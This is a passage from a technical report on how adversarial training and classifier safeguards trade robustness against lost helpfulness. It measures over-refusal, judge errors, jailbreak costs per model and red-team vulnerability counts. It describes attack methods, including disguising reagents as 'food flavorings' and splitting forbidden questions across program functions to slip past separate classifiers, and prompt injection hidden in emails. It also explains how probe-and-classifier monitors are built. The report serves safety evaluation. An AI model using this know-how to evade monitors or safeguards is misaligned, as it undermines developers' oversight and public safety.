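Comparing both versions of a model on the same conversations also makes a small rise in refusals easier to detect. Anthropic described the rise from its 2025 classifiers as not statistically significant. It was 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or 19 extra refusals. A difference that small can look like chance if the evaluator compares the two overall refusal rates as though they came from separate samples. But a classifier placed around a model can only add refusals, so if the same conversations and replies went through both versions, the classifier caused all 19.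 The plausible range for the rate of refusals it adds would then be about 0.23% to 0.59%, and it would be wrong to call the increase "not significant".

Changes in answer quality take the most work to measure. Suppose the difference in score between the two versions' answers has a standard deviation of 0.2 across requests. An evaluator would then need about 154,000 pairs of answers to estimate an average loss of 0.002 to within 0.001. That is too many for experts to grade, so evaluators use language models as judges.

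### Errors by automated judges

When refusals are rare, a judge's false alarms distort the measured refusal rate far more than its misses do. Suppose a system refuses 50 of 10,000 requests, and a judge correctly labels 95% of the refusals but also labels 1% of ordinary answers as refusals. It reports about 47 real refusals and 100 false ones, so the measured rate is 1.47%, nearly three times the true rate of 0.5%.

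Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. If *s* is the share of real refusals that the judge catches and *f* the share of ordinary answers that it mislabels, then

*true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)*

In the example, the corrected refusal rate is (0.0147 − 0.01)/0.94, or 0.5%. But *f* has to be estimated from answers that people have labelled. If they check 300 ordinary answers and find three false alarms, *f* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, and the corrected refusal rate anywhere from zero to 1.3%. It would be better to read the 147 flagged replies, which removes the false alarms, and then check a sample of the rest for missed refusals.

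Comparing two versions under the same judge is easier, because *f* cancels when one reported rate is subtracted from the other. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by *s − f*, which is 0.94 here, so the error is small. This works only if the judge makes mistakes equally often on both versions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case study on biology questions in which that assumption failed badly. The value of *s − f*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.18 when one judge graded one model's answers and 0.53 when it graded another's. Using one correction for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Hardening often changes how a model words its refusals, so an evaluator should check the judge separately on each version.

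The mistakes are often mundane. Niloy and Rahaman's rule-based judge searched for refusal phrases with straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 80 refusals with curly ones as successful jailbreaks. It gave attack success rates of 16.8% for Llama 3 8B and 40.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. A language-model judge that assessed the content gave 17.2% and 18.4%, which narrowed the gap between the models from 24 percentage points to 1.2. Nobody had yet validated this second judge against human labels. Phrase filters can also be quite accurate. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), 63 of the 67 replies that a filter flagged were real refusals, and the other four were substantive answers with a refusal phrase in the middle.

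Polite or indirect refusals are easier to miss. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a judge often failed to recognise refusals phrased as explanations that the context was unclear. Judges can also mistake answers for non-answers. In a secondary test in *RefusalBench* (2026), which concerns biology research prompts, one judge labelled 58% of replies non-responsive, while two others labelled 17% and 11% of the same replies that way. Many of the disputed replies contained long technical answers.

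Judging whether an attack succeeded is even harder, because attacks can produce strange text. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared several judges with human labels. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of harmful replies but also flagged some harmless ones, while three general chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%. Adding a single refusal sentence before a harmful reply often changed their verdicts. A developer who trained a model to apologize and then answer anyway could therefore report a lower attack success rate without making the model safer. Averaging the scores of several judges may not help either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found no clear correlation between averaged judge scores and human assessments when the attacks and models differed from those used to validate the judges.

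### Comparing methods at equal robustness

Measuring *C* once for each hardening method can't show which is better, because one may simply be stricter. Suppose method A stops 90% of attacks at a cost of 0.002 and method B stops 99% at a cost of 0.01. Making A strict enough to stop 99% may raise its cost to 0.02, twice that of B. The evaluator therefore has to measure each method at several strictness settings, plot cost against robustness, and compare the curves at the level of robustness the developer needs. The curves can cross, so the better method may depend on that level.

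An evaluator can plot the whole curve for a classifier by scoring all the traffic once and then trying different thresholds on the stored scores. When the model's weights are hardened instead, each point usually takes another training run, which may be why many studies report only one point.

An evaluator can also hold the rate of false blocks fixed and compare robustness, as Anthropic did when it matched its classifiers on WildChat. For the 2025 system, which had two classifiers, the company tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false blocks. One limit allowed at most half a percentage point more blocks on WildChat's longer conversations. Evaluators should report results on data they didn't use to choose the threshold. Otherwise, as *The Entanglement Wall* points out, the threshold adapts to that benchmark.

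### Measuring robustness

Robustness to attack, the other axis of the curve, is at least as hard to measure. A defence that blocks only known jailbreaks may barely affect ordinary users and seem very effective until someone designs an attack for it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 recent defences with methods adapted to each and succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. An evaluator who relied on the original figures would have placed all 12 at the wrong point on the curve.

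Faulty attack software has a similar effect. Some attacks search for strings of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, and older programs accepted strings that no typed message could produce. *AdversariaLLM* found that correcting this and related errors raised attack success by up to 28% with the same models and attack method.

Even a correct attack success rate doesn't measure the attacker's effort. If attacks succeed on one model at the first attempt and on another at the tenth, both models score 100% on a test that allows ten attempts. Ehghaghi and colleagues count the arithmetic operations an attacker uses. Processing *L* tokens with a model that has *N* weights takes about 2*NL* operations. They add up the operations for the target model, the judge and any model that helps write the attack, and plot the share of successful attacks against the running total. A convenient summary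 is the number of operations needed for half the attacks to succeed.

For Qwen2.5 7B, an open-weight model, an attack that computes a disruptive string of text needed about 400 trillion operations to do so. Choosing at random from eight ready-made disguises needed about 23 trillion and succeeded more often within ten attempts. A sensible attacker would use the disguises, so the relevant figure for a defender is the computing needed for the least demanding attack that works. This measure includes the target's own computing, so a bigger model looks harder to attack even if it is just as easy to jailbreak. It also doesn't reflect what someone using a company's service pays, which is the listed price regardless of the computing involved.

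Money is easier to interpret for such attackers. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimate what it costs to find a universal jailbreak, which they define as one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons. Their imagined attacker tries each candidate prompt on 8 requests, drops it unless at least 4 succeed, and tests the survivors on about 100. The estimate is roughly

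*price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried*

For example, suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, one candidate in ten passes the first screen, and one in 200 is universal. The attacker makes 8 attempts with each candidate and another 95 with each one that passes, for an average of 17.5 per candidate. Trying 200 candidates takes 3,500 attempts and costs $70. Timm and colleagues also raise this figure when the successful prompts are variations on one idea, because the attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

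In tests in July 2026, the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of 1,000 randomly assembled candidates was universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, at most about 0.3% of such candidates would be universal, from which the report estimates a cost of at least $14,200 in each area.

These prices depend heavily on the attacker. Of the 1,000 random candidates, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok in at least one area, compared with 385 of the 500 that an experienced red-teamer assembled from the same components. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, so the $14,200 is a lower bound only for fixed prompts of this kind. The automated judge missed nearly a quarter of the successful jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample, which would tend to make the price estimates too high.

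Human red-teaming covers more inventive attacks but produces very few successes. Anthropic reports the number of serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts and the hours it took to find them. Its older classifier system had 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, and a newer one had 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. With only two events, the plausible range for the newer system is 0.001 to 0.032 per thousand, which includes the older system's entire range. Other evidence may favour the newer system, but these counts alone don't establish that it is more robust. When an evaluator plots such results against the cost to users, the error bars may be far wider for robustness than for cost.

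### Losses that leave no record

Refusals can drive people away, and that loss doesn't appear in any sample of requests. A pharmacist who has been refused twice may stop asking about overdoses and go back to a reference book. A laboratory's staff may hear about refusals from colleagues and never sign up. Silent testing misses both because it uses only requests that people sent before they had any reason to give up.

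Randomly assigning people to the hardened or the original version can detect some of this. If people with the hardened version come back less often, or ask fewer questions about medicine, we can use the difference to estimate how many were put off. This still misses people who stayed away because of the product's reputation, which affects both groups. The loss of helpfulness also depends on what people did instead of asking, not just on the number of lost requests. A pharmacist with a good reference book may have lost a few minutes, while someone with no other source may never have found the answer.

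Random assignment may also miss slightly worse answers, because users who don't notice the difference behave the same in both groups. Detecting these answers would require someone who can tell which answer is better to compare them directly.

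## What happens when the model's own weights are hardened

Most of the evidence on how much adversarial training reduces a model's helpfulness to ordinary users comes from open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion weights, which outside researchers can harden themselves and test before and after.

### How adversarial training works on text

The training data contain harmful requests, each with a harmful reply that the model should not give and a safe reply, usually a refusal, that it should. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, set out the procedure that most recent methods follow:

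1. Search for a version *x̂* of the request that makes the harmful reply as probable as possible.
2. Adjust the weights so that, after *x̂*, the harmful reply becomes less probable and the safe reply more probable.
3. In the same adjustment, make good answers to ordinary requests more probable.
4. Repeat with a new search, because the model has changed.

In symbols, training lowers the sum

*log P(harmful reply | x̂) − log P(safe reply | x̂) − log P(good answer | ordinary request)*

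averaged over the data. The third term, which guards against a model that refuses everything, protects only the kinds of request in its data. If the ordinary conversations are about homework and recipes, nothing in the sum penalises the model for refusing to explain how to kill a Python process.

The fresh search in step 4 makes a large difference. When Dékány and colleagues prepared all the training attacks in advance on the original Llama 3 8B, at least one test attack still worked for 52.5% of harmful requests. When they repeated the search instead, the figure was 25%.

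Searching for attacks in text takes a lot of computing because a program can't move a word slightly in the direction that raises the loss, as it can with a pixel. It has to try many replacements or have another model write many rewordings. Inside the model, however, each token becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that a program can shift much as it shifts pixels. Most shifted embeddings don't match any text a user could type, but finding them is far quicker. Dékány and colleagues estimate that hardening a model with 7 billion weights costs about $192 with an early text search and $20 with an embedding search.

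### The first methods

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches for attacks in text. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), from the same year, shifts embeddings, and latent adversarial training (LAT) shifts the activations in later layers. Dékány and colleagues tested all three on Zephyr 7B, an open-weight chat model. They used 40 harmful requests and counted the model as failing on a request if it complied with the original wording or with any of six kinds of jailbreak.

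| Zephyr 7B | Harmful requests broken | XSTest answered | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhardened | 100% | 98.8% | 56.2% | 6.14 |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 33.6% | 56.1% | 5.02 |
| CAT | 70.0% | 50.8% | 54.8% | 5.55 |
| LAT, own outputs | 97.5% | 93.2% | 55.4% | 6.21 |
| LAT, stored answers | 52.5% | 38.4% | 22.9% | 5.44 |

The LAT rows differ in the helpfulness term. One version penalises the model for moving away from what it would have said before hardening, and the other trains it to imitate stored answers. The first stayed helpful but gained almost no protection, while the second gained some but its MMLU score fell to about the level of random guessing. Poor tuning may explain part of this, since the researchers found LAT hard to tune and a publicly released LAT version of Llama 3 8B resisted attacks better than theirs.

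Circuit breakers, also from 2024, instead train the model so that internal states leading to harmful output turn into nonsense. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no loss from this method on Llama 3 8B, with MMLU falling from 63.8% to 63.6% and XSTest compliance rising from 66.0% to 67.2%. But the method's training data included XSTest, so that score doesn't measure how the model treats new borderline questions. At least one of five attacks also still succeeded for 94% of the harmful requests.

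### MixAT and the loss in ordinary answers

MixAT combines the two kinds of search. In half of the training batches, it shifts the embeddings of a plain harmful request. In the other half, it shifts the embeddings of a version that another model has already reworded persuasively, so the quick search over embeddings starts in a region where real jailbreaks are found.

| Model | Harmful requests broken | XSTest answered | MMLU | MT-Bench |
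|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100% → 15.0% | 98.8% → 74.0% | 56.2% → 55.8% | 6.14 → 5.43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% → 25.0% | 98.0% → 40.0% | 60.8% → 59.1% | 7.33 → 5.56 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% → 15.0% | 99.2% → 40.4% | 77.7% → 75.6% | 8.53 → 6.23 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% → 7.5% | 98.8% → 47.2% | 81.1% → 80.7% | 8.54 → 7.03 |

The protection is much better than with the earlier methods, and MMLU scores barely fall. XSTest compliance drops by 25 to 59 points, and most discussions of hardening focus on this loss.

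For the average user, the drop in MT-Bench score probably matters more than the refusals on XSTest. Suppose one request in 1,000 resembles those in XSTest. Llama 3 8B stopped answering 58% of them, which lowers average helpfulness by about 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1. If we divide MT-Bench scores by 10 and treat them as helpfulness on the same scale, the drop from 7.33 to 5.56 lowers it by 0.177, about 300 times as much. This comparison is crude and MT-Bench is a small test, but a decline in the quality of every answer can easily outweigh severe over-refusal on rare requests.

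Greater robustness probably did not cause this decline. Dékány and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen2.5 32B on reworded requests alone, without shifting embeddings. At least one attack still succeeded on each of the 40 harmful requests, so the training had not improved the model's worst-case robustness. Its MT-Bench score still fell to 7.16, close to MixAT's 7.03.

A more likely cause is the third term in the sum, which teaches the model to imitate stored answers that may be worse than its own. The LAT version that trains a model to stay close to its own earlier outputs fits this explanation, since it kept Qwen2.5 14B's MT-Bench score at 8.26. But it also left 75% of harmful requests open to attack, so the score may instead reflect weaker hardening. A training run with the helpfulness term and no attacks would settle which explanation is right.

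MixAT also lets developers adjust the strength of the hardening after training. It stores its changes in an adapter, a small set of added weights that developers can multiply by any number. On Zephyr, multipliers between 0.5 and 1 gave good robustness with little loss of helpfulness, while larger ones led to many more refusals. Developers can therefore measure the trade-off between helpfulness and robustness at many strengths from a single training run.

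### Training on more ways of asking

A model can withstand elaborate attacks and still comply with a harmful request when someone puts it in the past tense or translates it. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contain only a few of the ways people might phrase each request. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), adds more phrasings using a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document. Given a harmful answer, the diffusion model writes requests that might naturally have come before it. The researchers generated 1,000 requests for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 that worked best on the target model, and ran the embedding search on those.

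A theorem gives the reason for expecting this to help. Let *M* be the largest size the loss can take, and let *ε* be the average gap between the generator and real language, measured as the largest difference in the probability that the two assign to any set of requests. The average loss under attack on generated requests then differs from that on real ones by at most

*2Mε*

because moving a share *ε* of the probability from some requests to others can change the average by no more than 2*M* times that share. A better generator therefore makes training a better guide to real attacks. The theorem says nothing about helpfulness.

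On Llama 3 8B, CAT and DAT had the same measured cost. Both lowered XSTest compliance from 66.0% to 46.4% and left MMLU within 0.1 points of where it started. But at least one of the five attacks broke 88% of the harmful requests under CAT and only 36% under DAT. On Qwen2.5 14B, DAT cut the share of broken requests from 100% to 18%, while XSTest compliance fell from 74.8% to 46.4% and MMLU from 78.9% to 77.3%. (XSTest scores aren't comparable between studies. Unhardened Llama 3 8B answered 98% of the prompts by Dékány and colleagues' count.)

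The comparison favours DAT in one respect, because the attack that broke the other methods uses the same kind of generator that produced DAT's training data. On the other four attacks, DAT did about as well as MixAT. Still, the experiments suggest that extra data can improve protection without further loss of performance, as it did for image classifiers. Going from 1 to 16 generated requests per behaviour cut the generator attack's success rate from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed near 40%.

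### Why shifting numbers protects against text

It isn't obvious why practice against embeddings that nobody can type should help against typed jailbreaks. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation based on a simplified transformer. Its prompt contains *N* pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a linear rule, and it has to predict the output for a new input. During training, an attacker may shift each embedding by up to *ε*. In the test, the attacker changes the last *M* inputs themselves by up to *ρ*. The average squared error under attack is then at most a constant plus a multiple of

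*(1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)*

where the *σ*s, the singular values of the embedding matrix, measure how much it stretches inputs in each direction. A larger *ε* in training lowers this limit on the damage that changed inputs can do. So does a more even stretch. With *σ*s of 2 and 1 and no adversarial training, the fraction is 17/1, or 17. With *ε* = 1 it is 8.5. With two equal *σ*s of 1.5 it is only 2, even at *ε* = 0.

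Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model also implies a cost without any attack. In the simplest case, with a single input of variance 1 and very many examples, the model predicts the correct value multiplied by

*σ²/(σ² + ε²)*

At *σ* = 1 and *ε* = 0.5, every prediction is 20% too small. The trained model gives less weight to its inputs, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. A chat model is very different from this toy model, but the formula shows how hardening can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

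The analysis led to a new method, ER-CAT, which adds a penalty for uneven singular values. Fu and Wang tested it on six models against six attacks. To measure helpfulness, they had a judge compare each model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, correcting for length. The attack column covers one of the six attacks, which searches for a disruptive string of text. Each cell lists the results for the unhardened model, then CAT, then ER-CAT.

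| Model | Win rate on ordinary instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9%, 36.7%, 65.1% | 84.6%, 12.6%, 16.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0%, 15.8%, 29.1% | 74.6%, 7.4%, 7.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.7%, 67.5%, 65.8% | 41.0%, 23.6%, 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0%, 45.7%, 29.7% | 11.2%, 3.4%, 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1%, 77.1%, 74.1% | 71.2%, 20.6%, 16.8% |
| Gemma 2B | 64.0%, 41.8%, 40.4% | 41.8%, 18.0%, 16.0% |

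CAT lowers the win rate on everyday instructions by 14 to 75 points, and ER-CAT lowers it by 12 to 62. These are the largest losses in any of the recent studies. ER-CAT is more helpful than CAT on two models and less helpful on four.

Even the improvement on Vicuna and Mistral may not come from the new penalty. The researchers weighted the adversarial part of the loss at 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT, and a lower weight alone could leave a model more helpful. When they varied the penalty's strength between 0.2 and 1, the results showed no consistent trend.

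### Concentrating on the hardest attacks

Robust optimisation enters adversarial training directly in WARDEN, a method from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*. The usual procedure gives every attack in the training data equal weight. WARDEN minimises the loss under the worst reweighting of those attacks, within a limit on how far the weights may depart from equality, so its uncertainty set is a collection of weightings. The worst weighting gives an example with loss *L* a weight proportional to

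*exp(L/τ)*

where *τ* is a positive number that controls how sharply the weights differ. If three attacks have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 3, the fourth gets 29% of the weight at *τ* = 10 and 71% at *τ* = 1. The method can sit on top of CAT, MixAT or others, since it changes only how training adds up the losses.

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues tested WARDEN on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using four kinds of attack. The best result was on Zephyr, where MixAT with WARDEN cut the average attack success rate from 85.6% to zero. The average of four helpfulness tests barely changed, from 79.9% to 79.8%, although one of those tests, MMLU, fell from 59.1% to 57.4%. On Llama 3 8B, one version of CAT with WARDEN also stopped every attack, but the model then answered only 65% of a set of harmless questions, down from 100%. Another version still answered all of them but let 4.5%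 of attacks through, compared with 5% for the unhardened model.

The harmless set has only 40 questions, so a model could answer all of them and still have a true refusal rate of about 7%. The set also seems too easy, since Zephyr with MixAT answered 97.5% of the same 40 questions but only 74% of XSTest in Dékány and colleagues' tests. The near-zero loss of helpfulness on Zephyr is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

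### Giving a model several ways to refuse

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, start from the weakness that refusal in many models depends heavily on one direction in the activations, which is one combination of the model's internal numbers. If researchers remove the component along that direction, the model stops refusing. All six kinds of jailbreak that Coalson and Hong examined weaken this component, by as much as 83%.

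Their method gives the model spare mechanisms for refusal. In each of ten rounds, it finds a direction that currently controls refusal, removes that direction and all the earlier ones from the activations, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without them. On harmless requests, it leaves the activations unchanged and trains the model to keep its original outputs. The harmless training data include 200 prompts from XSTest, and the test uses 50 others. The table's fourth column shows the share of 1,000 everyday requests that the model answered, and the fifth shows its average accuracy on six sets of reasoning and knowledge questions.

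| Model | Attack success | XSTest answered | Everyday requests answered | Accuracy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 72% → 46% | 99.3% → 97.4% | 58.5% → 57.9% | 6.0 → 5.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 98% → 92% | 98.9% → 98.3% | 61.2% → 61.0% | 6.4 → 6.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 98% → 88% | 97.5% → 97.1% | 61.2% → 60.3% | 6.8 → 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 100% → 76% | 97.4% → 96.2% | 67.5% → 67.1% | 6.8 → 6.5 |
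| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | 94% → 96% | 98.7% → 98.4% | 68.4% → 68.0% | 7.0 → 7.1 |

Qwen2.5 14B comes closest to hardening without a loss. Its two-point gain on XSTest comes from a single prompt, and its other changes are tiny. Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, refused about a quarter more of the XSTest prompts than before hardening.

The helpfulness data account for much of the good results. When Coalson and Hong raised the weight of the helpfulness term from 0 to 2 on Gemma 2 2B, compliance with harmless requests rose from 40.8% to 94.5%, while attack success rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. Replacing the model's own answers in the training data with another model's lowered compliance by 5.6% and made attacks more successful. Some of the remaining loss in helpfulness looks avoidable. When the researchers trained an adapter with about 5% as many weights, Gemma 2 9B's average compliance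 on the two refusal tests rose from 86.1% to 94.4%, with about the same resistance to attack.

A small loss of helpfulness can also mean that the training changed little. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (2025), an attacking model learns to write requests that expose the target model's weaknesses, and the target learns to resist them. On Llama 3 8B, refusals of XSTest prompts rose only from 44.0% to 45.6%, but the share of plain harmful requests that succeeded fell only from 7.5% to 6.25%. On the less guarded Mistral 7B, that share fell from 56.25% to 11.25%, and XSTest refusals rose from 20.0% to 40.9%. MT-Bench scores hardly changed on either model.

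### Agents that read hostile text

Software agents face a related attack, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Because the user is innocent, the agent should ignore the hidden instructions and finish the job rather than refuse. This makes any loss of helpfulness from hardening easy to measure, because the agent either completes a harmless task or doesn't.

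*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hardened two small models against attacks from two existing programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith. It trained each model either by imitation, in which the model copies recorded correct actions, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for finishing the task without obeying the attacker. It then gave the models 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a test set of office, banking and travel errands. The last row of the table shows the paper's own method.

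| Training | Qwen3-4B, tasks completed | Llama-8B, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 (61.9%) | 39 (40.2%) |
| RL-Hammer attacks, reinforcement | 53 (54.6%) | 29 (29.9%) |
| RL-Hammer attacks, imitation | 48 (49.5%) | 15 (15.5%) |
| PISmith attacks, reinforcement | 59 (60.8%) | 25 (25.8%) |
| PISmith attacks, imitation | 52 (53.6%) | 16 (16.5%) |
| PIPETTE | 63 (64.9%) | 40 (41.2%) |

The smallest drop is one task, which could easily be chance. The largest is 24 of the 39 tasks that Llama-8B could do before hardening. Among the four standard runs on each model, those that kept more tasks mostly gave less protection. The strongest of three attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time in the run that lost one task and 15% of the time in the run that lost 12.

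That looks like a trade-off, but it is a trade-off among methods that He and colleagues then improved on. Their attack program earns a reward for finding new strategies instead of rewording old ones. During hardening, the agent learns to check whether the text it has just read contains instructions, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also gets feedback on every token. If *z⁺* tells the model to ignore the hidden instruction and *z⁻* tells it to obey, the score of a token is

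*log [P(token | z⁺) / P(token | z⁻)]*

which is positive for tokens that are more likely when the model is ignoring the attack. A single pass-or-fail score for a long task can't show where the agent went wrong, so an agent that resists the attack but stops halfway gets the same zero as one that obeys it.

With this method, Llama-8B completed one more harmless task than before hardening, and the more effective of two adaptive attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time, down from 17.5%. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, that attack's success rate fell from 70% to 5%, and the model completed one fewer of the 91 harmless tasks. With an earlier defence, SecOPD, the same model completed nine fewer. Gains of one or three tasks don't show that hardening makes agents better, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that it must make them noticeably worse. The adaptive attacks used a small attacking model and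 about 250 attempts on each of 40 cases, so an attacker with more resources might succeed more often.

### Reasoning about rules and answering in part

PIPETTE's checks adapt deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. Earlier evidence cited by He and colleagues indicates that this helps models resist unfamiliar jailbreaks, and their own experiment separates the effect of the reasoning from that of the token scores. Qwen3-4B completed 58 harmless tasks after reinforcement learning alone, 59 with the reasoning added, and 63 with the token scores added.

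The reasoning helped more when an attack was present, raising the share of user tasks completed from 45.5% to 56.9% and lowering attack success from 3.6% to 2.4%. A model that thinks before acting seems better able to separate the hidden instruction from the data around it. The extra thinking didn't slow the agent much. Depending on the type of task, the fully trained agent used between 28% fewer and 16% more tokens than the unhardened one.

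Most of the adversarial methods above push the model towards refusing any request that looks harmful, and protect helpfulness with separate data about other subjects. GPT-5's training instead rewards what OpenAI calls safe completions, which are partial answers. It rewards safety and helpfulness in the same reply, even on the borderline requests where the losses on XSTest arise.

In Yuan and colleagues' controlled comparison, this training improved both, but the comparison doesn't show how well such a model withstands a determined attacker. An obvious next experiment would be to keep the search for attacks but replace the refusals in the training data with safe partial answers.

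### From small models to frontier ones

Small open models are good for finding causes because researchers can start from identical weights, change one part of the training and repeat the test. This is how they found that the helpfulness data and the detail of the feedback matter so much. Even one model that becomes robust with no measurable loss also shows that the loss isn't inevitable on those tests, at that level of protection.

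The sizes of the losses are a poor guide to how much frontier models would lose. Dékány and colleagues hardened finished models in 300 training steps, at a cost of less than $60 per model. A frontier developer can build resistance into a much longer training process, with many more borderline examples. A developer that also runs classifiers around the model can rely less on hardening the weights. But frontier models face more persistent attackers than any in these tests, and withstanding them may require stronger training.

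The results also don't show that larger models lose less helpfulness. MixAT lowered Zephyr 7B's XSTest score by 25 points and Qwen2.5 32B's by 52. Coalson and Hong's method reduced helpfulness more in Gemma 2 9B than in Gemma 2 2B, but didn't reduce it in Qwen2.5 14B. These models also differ in their original safety training, which may matter more than their size. Measuring the effect of hardening on a frontier model would require two copies that differ only in the hardening, and at present only the developer can make them.

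## What deployed safeguards have cost users

In a silent test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, an Anthropic classifier flagged one query in 2,000. Six months later, the same kind of classifier affected up to one session in 20 on Claude Fable 5, and biologists could hardly use the model for their work. The results differ mainly because Anthropic decided to block much more on Fable 5.

### The 2025 classifiers

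Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, named after the written list of rules used to train them, screened conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic tested them on 10,000 jailbreak prompts it had generated. The classifiers cut the share that worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

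Those costs come from a less strict system than the one with the best-known robustness result. In that result, 183 red-teamers failed to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype, which refused too many harmless queries and used too much computing power to be practical. Anthropic then loosened it, and people found a universal jailbreak in the public trial that followed. The loosening may not be the reason, because the trial also attracted more experienced attackers and used different questions. Either way, neither version combined an unbroken record with a low refusal rate.

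### A cheap screen and a closer look

The 2025 system used one classifier for requests and another for replies, and attackers exploited this separation. Some told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that its reply looked harmless by itself. Others scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. In its second-generation work, published in January 2026, Anthropic replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with the request. This made it harder for attackers to find disguises that worked, but the safeguards needed 50% more computing.

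Few conversations need such close attention, so the company then split the check into two stages. The final design works like this:

1. While the model writes, a probe scores every exchange. The probe is a simple formula that multiplies the model's activations by fixed weights and adds them up.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange.
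3. The system computes *0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score* and blocks the reply if the result is too high.

The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model computes anyway. For an open model with 27 billion weights, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

The probe passes about 550 of every 10,000 queries to the second stage, and the system blocks about 5. The probe can therefore raise many false alarms without users noticing. If it made the final decision at the same threshold, it would block 5.5% of all traffic.

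Anthropic also trained the probe in a way that discourages false alarms. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, so when a conversation starts innocently and turns dangerous later, even its innocent opening has the label "harmful". Ordinary training would make the probe suspicious of such openings. Anthropic instead gave the error at each token a weight proportional to

*exp(z/τ)*

where *z* is the probe's score, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and *τ* controls how sharply the weights differ. With *τ* = 1, a token scoring 3 counts about 400 times as much as one scoring −3. The probe can then leave innocent openings alone, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a heavy penalty. This suits the way people use the system, since a single flag cuts off the rest of an answer. The averaging prevents one alarming word from causing a flag.

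The table compares the four systems that Anthropic tested. The computing figures are relative to the older design. The ranges are 95% intervals, calculated by assuming that vulnerabilities are rare, independent events.

| System | Extra computing | Serious vulnerabilities found | Range per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% |
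| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38% in 2025. When the researchers rebuilt the older design for their own comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the final rate is 32% lower than that. The rebuilt system therefore already showed about 93% of the improvement. Much of that may be due to its threshold, which the researchers set so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat. The 0.38% and 0.05% figures also come from different traffic, and the 0.38% is based on only 5,000 conversations.

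The final system refuses slightly more often than the two before it. Its clear advantage is that it needs less computing, only about 1% of what running the model takes. The probe by itself flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists may receive a disproportionate share of the remaining refusals.

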